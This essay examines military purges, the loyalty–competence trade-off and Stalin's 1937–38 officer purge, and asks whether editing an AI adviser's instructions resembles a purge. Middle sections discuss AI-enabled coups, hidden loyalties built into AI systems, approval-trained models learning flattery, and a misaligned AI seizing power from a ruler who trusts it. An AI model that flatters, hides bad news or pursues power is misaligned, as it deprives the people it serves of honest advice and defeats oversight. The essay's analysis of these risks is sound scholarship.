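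A dismissed general loses the power to reward his subordinates and his seat in the meetings where he could have found allies. Other officers avoid him for fear of guilt by association. Once nobody can organise against the ruler, he is less likely to be overthrown after losing a war. Argentina's junta removed Leopoldo Galtieri after he lost the Falklands war of 1982. Saddam Hussein had purged his potential rivals before he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and he kept power for more than a decade after a devastating defeat. Sudduth adds that rulers who gain power through violence and purges may also be quicker to use force abroad.

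The damage purges do to the army makes war less likely. Purges are a form of coup-proofing, which means arranging an army so that it cannot overthrow the ruler. This often makes the army worse at fighting. Frequent rotation, another form, keeps commanders from building a following but also from getting to know their troops. Sudduth argues that rulers who expect a war are therefore unlikely to dismiss experienced commanders just beforehand, and some reverse course when a foreign enemy becomes the greater danger, as Saddam did late in his war with Iran. Chinese leaders promoted officers with combat experience more often when foreign threats were high, for instance after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade.

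But the two effects work differently. Losing the army's best officers restrains the ruler only if he knows how weak the army has become, and Sudduth notes that frightened officers are unlikely to tell him. His freedom from punishment emboldens him whatever they report. So where the silencing effect is strong, he could become bolder without being restrained, and go to war with a worse army than he thinks he has.

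Sudduth reports that military purges in the past three years reduce the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13 per cent. The article cites cross-national data but does not give the countries, the years or the factors held constant. If 13 per cent is a proportional reduction, a ruler with an 8 per cent chance of losing power would lower it to about 7 per cent, a modest gain for removing much of the high command.

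The dataset in *Purging Militaries* extends an earlier one by Sudduth. Research assistants read news reports on 116 countries and recorded every incident in which a leader dismissed, demoted, arrested or killed officers or the ministers above them, and a second assistant checked each case. They noted the rank and number of the victims and the apparent reasons, such as rivalry, plotting, incompetence and criticism of the leader's policy. In most regions, about a quarter of authoritarian countries had a purge in any given year. The news reports may miss some purges, but rulers have a motive to publicise them in order to frighten others.

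A comparison based on such data can't easily show that purges make rulers safer, because rulers choose when to purge. Sudduth herself reports that they tend to purge top officers only when the army is too disorganised to mount a successful coup. Such rulers would have been safer than average anyway, so at least some of the 13 per cent may be due to the army's disorganisation rather than the purge.

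A ruler who protects himself from his officers with a large purge may also become more vulnerable to his own people. *Purging Militaries* finds that, across 108 authoritarian countries, governments killed fewer civilians in the five years after a purge of more than 100 officers, while smaller purges had no clear effect. This suggests that a large purge leaves the security forces less able or less willing to put down an uprising.

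### Generals who cannot use their skill

Even an able general who survives the purge may be of little use to the ruler in wartime. Kedziora and Stone explain this with a model in which a general receives a sign of whether it is a good moment to attack. A competent general always reads the sign correctly, and an incompetent one does no better than chance. Nobody knows for certain which kind a general is. The ruler sees only whether the general attacked and how the battle went, and then decides whether to keep him.

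A general who thinks he is 60 per cent likely to be competent, and who sees a favourable sign, should estimate an 80 per cent chance that attacking is right. If the worst he faces is a quiet retirement, he attacks when the sign is good and holds back when it is bad, which is what the ruler wants.

If dismissal means prison or death, a general may ignore signs of whether an attack would succeed. When the ruler rates him above his likely replacement, he can keep his post by never fighting, since that gives the ruler no new reason to doubt him. The ruler then misses chances to win. When the ruler rates him below the replacement, doing nothing will get him dismissed, so he attacks even when the signs are bad. Early defeats therefore tend to lead to more defeats, because generals who lose the ruler's trust become desperate.

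The ruler would gain from promising to treat dismissed generals well, but he can break that promise as easily as a promise not to punish bad news. He may also have a good reason to break it, since a disgraced general with friends in the army could return and lead a coup. But if he kills a general to protect himself, the other generals learn to put their own safety ahead of winning for him.

Kedziora and Stone find that the ruler's problem is worse when the generals are patriotic. He can get a pure careerist to follow the sign by sometimes dismissing generals who don't attack. This threat is believable because a careerist avoids all risk once his job is secure, so the ruler doesn't care which careerist he has. A patriot will use his skill later in the war, so the ruler always wants to keep the abler general and can't credibly threaten to dismiss him at random.

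Kedziora and Stone illustrate their theory with examples from the Second World War, but the theory would be easier to test within one country, by comparing how generals fought before and after the ruler began to kill the ones who failed. They also cite research that complicates Sudduth's account of unpunished rulers. It found that defeat shortens autocrats' time in office but not democratic leaders'. Both findings can be true if the autocrats who fall after a defeat are mostly those who still have a strong party or officer corps around them.

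### Purges that safety explains badly

Rulers who purge for safety should target the officials who could do them most harm, and they often do. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, find that dictators are more likely to purge the first generation of a regime's elite, who have more power and better connections than later arrivals. Egypt's Free Officers also fit this pattern, but Ketchley and Wenig find that they kept competent men, which is difficult to explain if competence is itself the threat. Skilled civilians such as irrigation engineers don't command troops, so the trade-off between competence and safety probably applies much more to soldiers and spies than to other officials.

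Rulers sometimes purge people who pose no threat to them. Goldring argues in *Purges* that dictators also purge to find scapegoats when the public is angry. A ruler who dismisses his agriculture minister after a bread riot is protecting himself from the crowd, and the minister's loyalty is irrelevant. The trade-off also doesn't predict that a ruler will kill harmless men to frighten the rest, although that could make him safer. If we count every such case as a trade for safety, the view explains everything and can't be tested. Ketchley and Wenig avoid this problem by measuring how threatening each man was independently of whether he was later purged.

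The timing of purges is also a problem for this view. According to Egorov and Sonin, the most insecure rulers should prefer dull advisers. But Sudduth, in *Replication Data for: Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, argues that leaders become less likely to begin coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises. Part of the reason, according to her earlier thesis, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga, 2013), is that moving against strong rivals may provoke the coup the ruler fears, even though it makes him safer in the long run. Perhaps frightened rulers fill vacant posts with mediocre people and wait until they are secure before removing anyone powerful. In that case, the major purges would come from rulers who needed them least at the time.

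A ruler may also have less drastic ways to protect himself, in which case he doesn't need a purge to stay in power. Baturo and Olar conclude that autocrats survive by managing their elites in more mundane ways than one would expect from accounts centred on conflict. Egorov and Sonin mention another model, in which the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him in check by underfunding him.

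Finally, the models assume that the ruler judges the danger correctly. The ruler with stakes of 105 chose the mediocre adviser because he believed that the opposition would offer an able one a tempting reward seven times in ten. If the true figure is one in ten, his expected loss with the able adviser would have been 11.8, and he has accepted a loss of 24.1 to avoid a betrayal that would probably never have come. He won't discover the mistake, because he has got rid of the man whose loyalty would have revealed it.

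## Is changing an AI adviser the same act as a purge?

A ruler who fears his ablest advisers could consult a language model in place of some of them. If its answers were critical of his war plan, someone in his office could edit its instructions until they weren't. This isn't a purge by definition, because no official loses his post, but it could remove dissent from the ruler's advice as a purge does. Some people see the edit as the same act, only easier to carry out, while others see it as ordinary maintenance of a tool. Some also hope that AI advisers would leave rulers better informed, because a machine has no career or life to protect.

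### The same act, cheaper and quieter

The argument that the two acts are the same starts from a ruler's dependence on other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed others to cooperate, and that capable enough AI could replace those people. A leader could have systems built to be loyal only to him, or a developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that everyone else trusts.

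The AI company Anthropic makes a similar argument in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and colleagues write that soldiers, officials and citizens have checked illegitimate power by refusing to go along with it, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. They want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

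The argument extends to advisers, though neither work is mainly about them. A general who objects to a plan is also one of the many hands, because the ruler needs his knowledge and his help in drawing up the orders. If the ruler gives this work to an AI adviser, which sorts the intelligence, compares the options and drafts the orders, its controller can decide in advance which objections it will raise. In November 1937 Hitler had to listen to Fritsch and Neurath, and Hossbach wrote down what they said. An AI adviser instructed to treat British neutrality as settled might have raised no objection.

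A ruler who purges his generals also loses experienced officers and may provoke the coup he fears, whereas changing a paragraph of an AI adviser's instructions takes a few minutes. He would therefore probably change the adviser more often and for smaller reasons. Few rulers would dismiss a good agriculture minister over one gloomy harvest forecast, but a member of the ruler's staff could change the assumptions behind an AI adviser's forecast the same afternoon.

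A dismissed human adviser is also still alive and can oppose the ruler, as Beck did after leaving office when he joined the conspiracy that tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. When a controller replaces a model, no former adviser remains to remember the objection unless someone has kept the old version or its answers.

This argument is strongest if AI has already displaced the human advisers. If generals still sit on the war council, editing an AI adviser leaves them free to disagree, while a purge removes some of them and frightens the rest. A general might still find it harder to persist when the AI's advice and all his colleagues contradict him. Editing one AI system also doesn't frighten others into silence. But if many ministries share one system, a single edit can change the advice they all receive, which no single dismissal could do.

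### A tool that its owner has to set up

Hardly anyone seems to have argued that a ruler who changes an AI adviser is doing something different from a purge, perhaps because the difference seems obvious to people used to changing software. The argument is that a general, unlike an AI adviser, holds an office under the law, owes a duty to the state as well as to the ruler, and can lose his career, his liberty or his life. The AI has no mandate of its own. A controller who replaces one sentence of its instructions isn't overriding an independent official, since he or someone like him wrote the original sentence too.

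Two legal criticisms of Anthropic's document can be used to argue that changing an AI adviser isn't a purge, though neither discusses a ruler's advisers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, objects to comparing a model's refusal to a soldier's, saying that we reserve conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. An article in Lawfare argues that a constitution limits a ruler's power to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this. If a model's refusal isn't an act of conscience, a controller who removes it violates nobody's conscience. And if the document gives the public no claim against the company, the public loses no right when someone changes the model.

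An AI adviser also has no neutral setting. Someone has to choose its model, instructions and documents, and if the owner doesn't, the supplier will. Anthropic treats much of this as normal, and lets business customers switch off Claude's default of giving balanced views on controversial topics, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. A war staff could have a good reason to do the same, such as reading the strongest case for an attack before the case against it.

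Finally, an owner who saved the AI's old instructions can restore them and get the old advice back, but a general who returns from prison will probably be careful about what he says for the rest of his career.

Unlike a purge, changing an AI adviser sends nobody to prison. If the wrong of a purge lies in what happens to its victims, that difference may settle the question, although Anthropic calls the moral status of its own models "deeply uncertain". But it makes no difference to the quality of the ruler's decisions, because the ruler loses the same warning whether the man who would have given it is in prison or the model that would have produced it has new instructions.

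Motive separates a controller who corrects a model that misreads maps from one who edits a model because he dislikes what it found on them. The fact that every owner must configure his tools doesn't remove this difference, just as a ruler's need to appoint generals doesn't turn his purges into reshuffles.

I think the harder problem is that the controller may not be able to tell which of these he is doing. A ruler who is sure that Britain will stay out of the war will see a contrary answer as an error and think he is fixing the adviser by removing it. Being able to reverse the change may not help him for the same reason, since he will restore the old instructions only if he comes to believe that the old advice was better.

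### An adviser with nothing to fear

On the hopeful view, the main problem is that advisers are afraid. The railway officers in the earlier example stopped reporting the ammunition figure because their chief had lost his post. A language model has no post to lose, so it could report five days' supply as readily as thirty. Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice instead of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". The ruler also doesn't need to convince a model that he won't punish it for bad news, a promise his generals have no reason to believe.

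An AI adviser could also read reports that no official has time to read. In the earlier war example, a ruler whose warnings passed through three officials lost about 3 on average. If an AI adviser read the first official's reports directly, 90 per cent of warnings would get through and the ruler would gain 7.6. This would last only while the first official kept writing as before, and he may start to soften his reports once he knows the AI reads them.

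The best-known case against this hope is *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), a Foreign Affairs essay. It treats political systems as feedback systems, in which governments act and then try to learn whether their policies worked. Democracies learn from elections, opposition parties and the press. Autocracies suppress these, so machine learning (programs that find patterns in data) looks to their rulers like a way to learn what people think without the risk of letting them say it.

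Farrell and colleagues argue that an AI adviser will probably repeat the ruler's prejudices back to him. His ideology influences the goals set for the programs and how officials interpret the results. Suppose a government uses its arrest records to train a program to identify dissidents. The program will flag the kinds of people the police already distrust, the police will arrest more of them, and the new arrests will appear to confirm the program's results. The same thing can happen in a democracy, but there the people it targets can protest. In an autocracy, the program has the same biases as the officials, and nobody in a position to correct the mistake can see it.

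Most of the evidence in the essay shows how badly information travelled without such programs. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease, but local officials didn't use it when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. They punished a doctor who reported the virus, and kept declaring that there were no new cases until important political meetings were over. An AI adviser that relied on their figures would have been as wrong as the ministers in Beijing, even if it never withheld bad news.

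The spiral, in which the programs make the delusion worse over time, is a prediction based on these cases. The essay appeared just before chatbots became widely used, and it discusses language models mainly as a source of disinformation. A language model trained on text published in many countries might contradict the ruler's officials on matters that foreigners write about, such as the mood of a neighbour's parliament. It would be much less able to contradict them about the contents of his own depots, because his officials are the only source.

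Advisers also agree for reasons other than fear. Developers who train an AI model on people's approval reward it much as the boss in Prendergast's theory rewards yes-men, so the model can learn to agree without having a career to protect.

The people who run the adviser have careers to protect. If the transport ministry maintains the system that tells the ruler his railways have failed, the transport minister faces the same risk as an officer who reported it in person. He could protect himself by removing the weakest railway lines from the documents the adviser reads. I think this is the most serious objection to the hopeful view, because officials' fear could again keep bad news from the ruler even though the adviser fears nothing.

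Later work has gone beyond the question of what a ruler knows. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of research on the use of AI in decisions to go to war. This use is closer to a general's advice than the policing and censorship programs that Farrell and colleagues had in mind. Davidson and colleagues worry about a ruler who no longer depends on other people, whereas Farrell and colleagues worry about one who is deluded and may fall because of it. The same ruler could be both, and would then keep making bad decisions with nobody able to remove him.

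### What happens to the loyalty–competence trade-off

In the Egorov–Sonin models, a ruler with much to lose appoints a mediocre adviser because an able one can tell when treason would be to his own advantage. An AI adviser collects no reward from the next regime. If treason for reward were the only risk, the ruler would have no reason to prefer a weak AI system.

The ruler in the earlier example is vulnerable 30 per cent of the time and loses 105 if he falls. Suppose an AI adviser reads signs of danger correctly 95 per cent of the time, as the able man did. The table also shows the ruler's chance of surviving ten periods in a row if the danger is the same in each.

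| Adviser | Ruler chooses the wrong policy | Ruler falls | Ruler survives ten periods | Expected loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre man, loyal | 40% | 12% | 28% | 24.1 |
| Able man, betrays for a reward of 3 | 22% | 21% | 9% | 24.9 |
| AI adviser, unaltered | 5% | 1.5% | 86% | 9.6 |
| AI adviser, edited never to warn, and the ruler trusts it | 30% | 30% | 3% | 31.5 |

The ruler makes far better decisions with the unaltered AI adviser, which his subjects might welcome, but he is also far harder to remove, which they might regret.

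He also has less need of people who could stop him. Under the old trade-off, a ruler who wanted good advice had to keep capable men close to him, and those men could refuse an order, resign or plot. If he got rid of them, he got worse advice, and that prospect restrained him a little even when no law did. With an AI adviser, he can get rid of them and still have the information he needs.

The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt that rulers will silence their AI advisers. The edited adviser is the worst of the four for the ruler himself, so a ruler who understood this would leave his adviser alone. But he may think he is correcting an error, or someone else may make the edit. His staff might do it to please him, or his rivals might pay someone to do it.

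The bribe in the Egorov–Sonin model could go to the engineer who writes the AI adviser's instructions. He can see the same signs of weakness as the adviser and can make it report that all is well. A ruler who realises this may choose engineers for loyalty over skill and get a badly maintained adviser, so the trade-off may move from the adviser to the people who maintain it. It might be milder because the ruler can have two teams check each other's work, just as having two advisers made betrayal harder in the model.

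The AI adviser may also have something to gain. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued on the forum LessWrong that a person who uses AI to seize power must trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. That would make it easy for a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, to take power for itself. If that is possible, a ruler who replaced his generals with AI would again face an able adviser that might betray him, with fewer people to help him against it.

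### The AI system that advises the UAE's government

The United Arab Emirates has already given an AI system a formal place among its government's advisers. On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the country's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*, the official text, also lists the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies among the bodies the system would advise. It was to support their decision-making and analyse their decisions in real time. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reports that the rollout followed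 successful trials with the cabinet.

The system appears to be in service. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of "all federal, ministerial, and government company boards", which clearly covers the boards but less clearly the cabinet. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, the government also wants agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as giving advice, in half of its sectors and operations within two years. In April 2026 it renamed the Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council* explains that the council reviews policies and legislation for the cabinet and supervises the spread of AI through federal operations.

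There seems to be no public record of what the system has advised or who writes its instructions. The case shows that a government is willing to seat an AI system alongside its ministers, but not whether the system gives good advice or whether anyone has edited it to be more agreeable.

The arrangement weakens the argument that software has no office, because an advisory member of a cabinet has something like one, even if it has no rights. The June 2025 statement also named a new minister of foreign trade, Thani Al Zeyoudi, but a new version of the AI system could take over the old one's seat without any such statement.

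If the same AI system sits on every board, the boards' agreement is also weaker evidence. In the earlier war example, the silence of three independent, honest advisers was much stronger evidence for attacking than the silence of one. If all three had asked the same AI adviser and repeated its answer, their silence would be no stronger evidence than one adviser's. If someone had edited that AI never to object, their silence would be no evidence at all, but the ruler would still see all three agree.

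### The facts on which the positions part

Part of the disagreement is about what the purges did. If Stalin, Hitler and Saddam would have ignored frank advisers anyway, they lost little information by purging them, and a similar ruler would lose little by making his AI adviser agreeable. The main danger would then be losing people who could refuse his orders. But if these rulers had earlier changed their plans when officers objected, an edit that stops an AI adviser from objecting, made in a few minutes, could be very harmful.

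An owner may be able to change an adviser's tone, or its view on one question, without affecting its other judgements, in which case the comparison with a tool is a good one. But Anthropic reports that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model. If an adviser that has learned to agree about British neutrality also becomes more agreeable about ammunition, the change resembles a purge's effect on the officers who remain.

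A purge and a change to an AI adviser may also differ in who notices. Officers usually learn that a colleague has gone, even when they have to guess why. If a ministry edits the AI adviser, the ruler may be among those who don't know. In the war example, silencing an adviser did most of its harm when the ruler didn't know about it.

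## Stalin: the officer purge of 1937–38 and the ignored warnings of 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and took Stalin by surprise, although his agents, diplomats and border guards had reported German preparations for months. Four years earlier he had begun to have his own generals arrested and shot. Although the purge gave subordinates reason to keep bad news to themselves, a good deal of it still reached Stalin, and he rejected it because he thought Hitler would finish the war with Britain before starting another. The purge may have contributed to the surprise by removing people who could have persuaded him otherwise, but it probably did more harm by weakening the army that had to meet the attack.

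### From Tukhachevsky's arrest to November 1938

*The Purge of the Red Army and the Soviet Mass Operations, 1937–38* (Whitewood, 2015) uses Russian archives to reconstruct the fall of Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy head of the Red Army and its best-known strategist. In late April 1937 the secret police, the NKVD, forced confessions from several of its own arrested officers, who said that Tukhachevsky and other commanders were spying and planning a coup. On 10 May the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, sent Stalin a report claiming that agents of Germany, Japan and Stalin's exiled rival Leon Trotsky had penetrated the army. The same day the Politburo approved Tukhachevsky's transfer from his post to a provincial command on the Volga. The NKVD arrested him on 22 May. Four days later he confessed to leading a plot, and the transcripts of his interrogation are spattered with blood.

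In early June Stalin told a meeting of senior commanders that the Nazis had financed the conspiracy. On 11 June a closed court sentenced Tukhachevsky and seven other senior officers to death, and the NKVD shot them within a day. It arrested 980 more senior officers in the nine days after the trial. Officers and soldiers also denounced one another, and by August the army's political administration had received more than 10,000 letters about the supposed plot.

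The army carried out much of the purge itself. The historian Roger Reese, writing on HistoryNet in 2014, attributes about a third of the more than 9,500 arrests to the defence commissariat and the rest to NKVD sections attached to the army. In October 1937 the commissariat allowed military districts to expel suspect Communists from the party and relieve them of duty without consulting Moscow. In 1938 it ordered the districts to discharge officers of Polish, German, Latvian and other foreign backgrounds, and more than 11,000 men lost their posts.

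Whitewood dates the end of the purge to November 1938. According to Reese, Voroshilov forbade the districts in September 1938 to send the NKVD any more lists for ethnic checks, but they kept sending them until the commissariat and the NKVD issued a joint order in August 1939. Both dates can be right if the mass arrests stopped in 1938 and the vetting continued into 1939.

### How many officers, and out of how many

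According to Whitewood, the army discharged about 35,000 officers in 1937–38, the NKVD arrested nearly 10,000, and over 11,000 victims eventually got their posts back. His earlier thesis, *The Red Army and the Terror* (Whitewood, 2012), gives 35,000 as the minimum number affected in any way. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) cites 24,000 discharged and never reinstated, which equals Whitewood's 35,000 minus his 11,000.

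Reese thinks the purge removed at most 12.5 per cent of officers. Historians used to believe that it removed as many as 50,000 out of 100,000. Estimates of the number of victims have since fallen, and the officer corps has turned out to be larger, partly because the army added about 71,000 officers in 1937 and 1938 while it was discharging others.

The share was much higher among the most senior officers. Zakharov and Sonin traced the 1,844 men who had received general-grade ranks by the end of 1936 and were still alive in May 1937. They count an officer as repressed if a court had him shot or imprisoned, or if he died in custody before he was sentenced.

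| Rank, including equivalents | Officers | Repressed | Share of those whose fate is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Army commander | 35 | 31 | 91% |
| Corps commander | 113 | 97 | 87% |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 62% |
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 50% |
| All | 1,844 | 971 | 57% |

Of the 971, at least 780 were executed, 161 were sent to prison camps, 28 died awaiting trial and 2 killed themselves during arrest. The NKVD arrested another 117 but released them, most in 1939–40.

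Zakharov and Sonin's abstract reports that almost two-thirds of the generals were arrested and almost half executed, but their detailed counts come to about 59 and 42 per cent. A later conference abstract, Sonin (2025), also entitled *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, reports that over half were executed, which fits the number repressed better than the number shot. Reese's counts for the same ranks are lower, with 52 corps commanders discharged, at least partly because he counts the army's political officers separately.

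### Why these men

Many historians have argued that Stalin purged the army to increase his power over it. In his thesis, Whitewood objects that the timing was terrible, since war was coming and Stalin was spending heavily to build up the army that the purge was damaging. Whitewood concludes that Stalin sincerely believed foreign agents had infiltrated it.

Stalin had been hearing such claims for months. In January 1937 the Berlin correspondent of *Pravda*, the party newspaper, passed on a rumour that army leaders had secret ties to the Nazis. In March the NKVD reported that the French war minister had spoken of a possible German-sponsored coup by Soviet commanders. Germany may have spread such stories to make Stalin distrust his army. The stories were plausible because these officers had trained with the German army in the 1920s and early 1930s.

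In 1930, when the secret police implicated Tukhachevsky in an earlier supposed conspiracy, Stalin arranged for him to face his accusers and concluded that he was "100% clean". Whitewood thinks the delay between Tukhachevsky's transfer and arrest in May 1937 shows that Stalin was again checking the case. But Yezhov, the NKVD chief, was looking for a plot, and the additional evidence this time was more confessions obtained under torture. So Stalin may have ordered the purge on false information from subordinates who knew what he expected to hear.

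Zakharov and Sonin think that Stalin was guarding against a coup that nobody had yet planned. To test this, they work out whom a ruler should arrest if he knows of a plotter and if he doesn't. Suppose twelve generals might plot, each in contact with four others, and the ruler can arrest four. If he knows one of the plotters, he should arrest that man and the people around him, because the plot will have spread through his contacts. If he knows nothing, he should spread the arrests evenly, so that the remaining generals have too few links to gather enough conspirators. Clusters of victims would therefore suggest that the ruler was following up a plot rather than guarding against a future one.

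Sonin and his co-author reconstructed 6,749 pairs of officers and their immediate superiors from service records. The fates of the two men in a pair were almost unrelated, with a correlation of at most 0.043, where 1 would mean that they always shared the same fate. Men who had served under Tukhachevsky or his co-defendants were slightly more likely to be arrested in the spring of 1937, but after that their risk was about the same as everyone else's.

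They also estimated how much each characteristic of an officer changed his chance of repression when the others stayed the same. A typical forty-year-old in their data had a 66 per cent chance, and a typical sixty-year-old 38 per cent. Officers at corps level or above were 27 to 37 percentage points more likely to be repressed than brigade commanders. Ethnic Latvians had a 90 per cent chance, compared with 53 per cent for Russians. An official visit to Germany raised the chance by about 13 points, and service in the First Cavalry Army, the Civil War unit of Stalin's friends Voroshilov and Semyon Budyonny, lowered it by nearly 12.

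Zakharov and Sonin take the age effect as evidence that Stalin targeted the ablest officers. If the army promotes on both merit and years of service, the younger of two division commanders will usually be the better one, because he rose faster. That would fit Egorov and Sonin's theory that rulers fear able subordinates.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on rank or ethnicity. Zakharov and Sonin themselves say a ruler might fear younger men for a different reason, because they are more inclined to take political risks. Service as a major or above in the Tsar's army, another sign of competence, clearly increased the risk of being purged in only one of their two estimates. Generals who had won the Order of the Red Banner by 1926, when it was the only Soviet military decoration, were no more likely to be purged than others.

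The lack of clusters shows that Stalin and the NKVD were not simply working outwards from Tukhachevsky, but it is only weak evidence against Whitewood. A ruler who believed his army was full of spies, and didn't know who they were, would arrest men with foreign names and contacts throughout the officer corps, which is largely what happened. The age effect is harder for Whitewood to explain, since a sixty-year-old could spy as well as a forty-year-old. Both motives were probably at work, and the documents that might distinguish them remain classified.

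On either explanation, most of the victims were not dissenters. Officers could be targeted for being Latvian or having visited Germany, even if they had never told Stalin anything unwelcome. The nearest thing to dissent came from Tukhachevsky's own circle. Reese describes a long dispute in which these officers wanted to shift resources from cavalry to tanks and aircraft, and Voroshilov's friends resisted. Mikhail Meltyukhov, in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* (*Stalin's Lost Chance*), adds that in May 1936 Tukhachevsky and his supporters asked the Politburo to remove Voroshilov. Meltyukhov thinks that quarrel probably caused the purge. It might explain a few dozen arrests at the top, but a quarrel over one minister's job can hardly explain 35,000 discharges.

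### The fate of the intelligence chiefs

Stalin was especially suspicious of military intelligence. In May 1937 he said that it had fallen into the "hands of the Germans". Whitewood cites over 300 arrests in the case against it, including that of its deputy head, Artur Artuzov.

Five men led Soviet military intelligence between 1935 and April 1939, some only as acting chief: Jan Berzin, Semyon Uritsky, Alexander Nikonov, Semyon Gendin and Alexander Orlov. The NKVD shot all of them. Their successor, Ivan Proskurov, was a 32-year-old bomber pilot who had fought in the Spanish Civil War. In April 1940 senior commanders blamed his service for some of the army's failures in the war against Finland, and he defended it in front of Stalin. He is the chief who comes closest to being a dissenter. Stalin dismissed him that July. The security police arrested him in the first week of the German invasion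 and shot him in October 1941.

The NKVD also ran agents abroad and purged its own service too. In Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Pavel Fitin, who became head of NKVD foreign intelligence in 1939, recalls that Moscow summoned home almost all its station chiefs in 1938 and 1939 and that many of them fell victim to the repression. In March 1938 the party assigned some 800 educated Communists to rebuild the security services. They could learn the trade but not recover the station chiefs' knowledge of which agents tended to be right.

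General Filipp Golikov, who had come from commanding troops, replaced Proskurov. On 20 March 1941 he sent the leadership a long survey of reports about German intentions. It included an outline of an attack by three army groups that was close to the real plan. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack after defeating Britain or making peace with it. He told his readers to treat rumours and documents predicting war that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps German, intelligence.

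Golikov seems to have told Stalin what Stalin wanted to hear. He knew what had happened to his predecessors, and he put the alarming facts in the body of the report and a reassuring judgement at the end. Meltyukhov defends him, writing that the material was contradictory and that reports of talks between Britain and Germany seemed to support Golikov's conclusion. We can pick out the true reports only because we know what happened in June.

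Golikov also kept asking for intelligence about German forces. In a letter of 3 June 1941, which appears in a rough translation in Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups*, he asked for a recount of the German divisions east of the Oder and anything known about plans for operations against the Soviet Union. If he had only wanted to please Stalin, he would have had little reason to look for evidence that might prove his own March report wrong. He may have sincerely shared Stalin's view, although a service that had lost its experienced officers was less likely to have anyone who could argue him out of it.

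### What the warnings contained

An unusually good report reached Moscow on 29 December 1940, eleven days after Hitler signed the invasion plan, code-named Barbarossa. The Soviet military attaché in Berlin, General Tupikov, wrote that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare it in March 1941. Moscow asked for details. On 4 January Tupikov answered that his source relied on a secret order known to very few people, though the source had not seen it. He now gave the date as spring and said the Germans expected to defeat Britain first, which would leave them free to act in the east.

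Meltyukhov compares this with Hitler's actual directive, which set 15 May as the approximate date for completing preparations and required the army to defeat the Soviet Union before the war with Britain was over. Tupikov's source was right about the most important fact but wrong about the date and the order of the two wars. The report therefore gave some support to the belief that misled Stalin in June.

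In early April 1941 the security commissariat, which had taken over foreign intelligence from the NKVD that February, learned from an agent that the German air staff had finally approved its plan of attack. Vasily Khristoforov's *Первые дни войны по документам Центрального архива ФСБ России* (*The First Days of the War*) cites this and other warnings from the archive of Russia's security service. On 15 April a Soviet fighter forced down a German aircraft near the town of Rovno, well inside Soviet territory. The two airmen blew up their plane, but investigators recovered film of the railway station at Shepetovka and scraps of map showing a flight path across the Kiev region. Six days later the Soviet government protested to the German embassy, listing 80 such incursions in barely three weeks.

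The flights went on. On 12 June Lavrenty Beria, now head of the NKVD, reported to the party and the government that 185 aircraft had crossed the border from the German side since October, 91 of them since the beginning of May. Many had flown a hundred kilometres or more into the country, especially towards places where the army was building defences. Diplomats also sent warnings. The catalogue in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* lists a cipher telegram of 4 June from the Soviet envoy in Hungary, about a Slovak colleague's remarks on German preparations for an attack, and a telegram of 20 June from Tokyo on the inevitability of war.

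Stalin had reasons to doubt some of these warnings. According to Khristoforov, the Germans kept most of their strike aircraft in the west until the last days, as if they still meant to land in Britain. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, got his information from the German embassy there, and Meltyukhov says that this led him to pass on German disinformation unwittingly. By June several predicted dates had passed without an attack, which made any new date harder to believe.

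Soviet intelligence also misjudged German strength. At the end of 1938 it estimated that the German army had 7,300 tanks, but the army had only 3,474 when the war began eight months later. It underestimated German aircraft production in 1939, putting it at 330 to 350 a month when the true figure was 690. A ruler who believed the tank estimate would be more anxious to postpone a war.

The published warnings look clearer today than they did to Stalin because, as Meltyukhov points out, editors have mostly chosen documents that later events confirmed. The false reports that arrived alongside them remain largely unpublished, so we can't tell how many there were for each true one. He adds that other great powers' intelligence services were also unsure of Germany's intentions in the summer of 1941. Those services had not been purged, which suggests that the Soviet service might have been uncertain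 even without its purge.

### Stalin's answer on the report of 17 June

On 17 June Vsevolod Merkulov, head of the security commissariat, sent Stalin a report from an agent in the German air ministry. The agent said Germany had completed its preparations and could strike at any moment. Stalin wrote on the report, in obscene language, that Merkulov could tell his "source" to go to hell because the man was spreading disinformation.

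This is probably the best evidence that the silencing effect did not cause the surprise. The purge could not frighten the agent, a German in Berlin, and Merkulov passed on his warning, which Stalin read. If Stalin had mistaken his generals' silence for agreement, he would have answered that they saw no danger. Instead, he attacked the agent's credibility.

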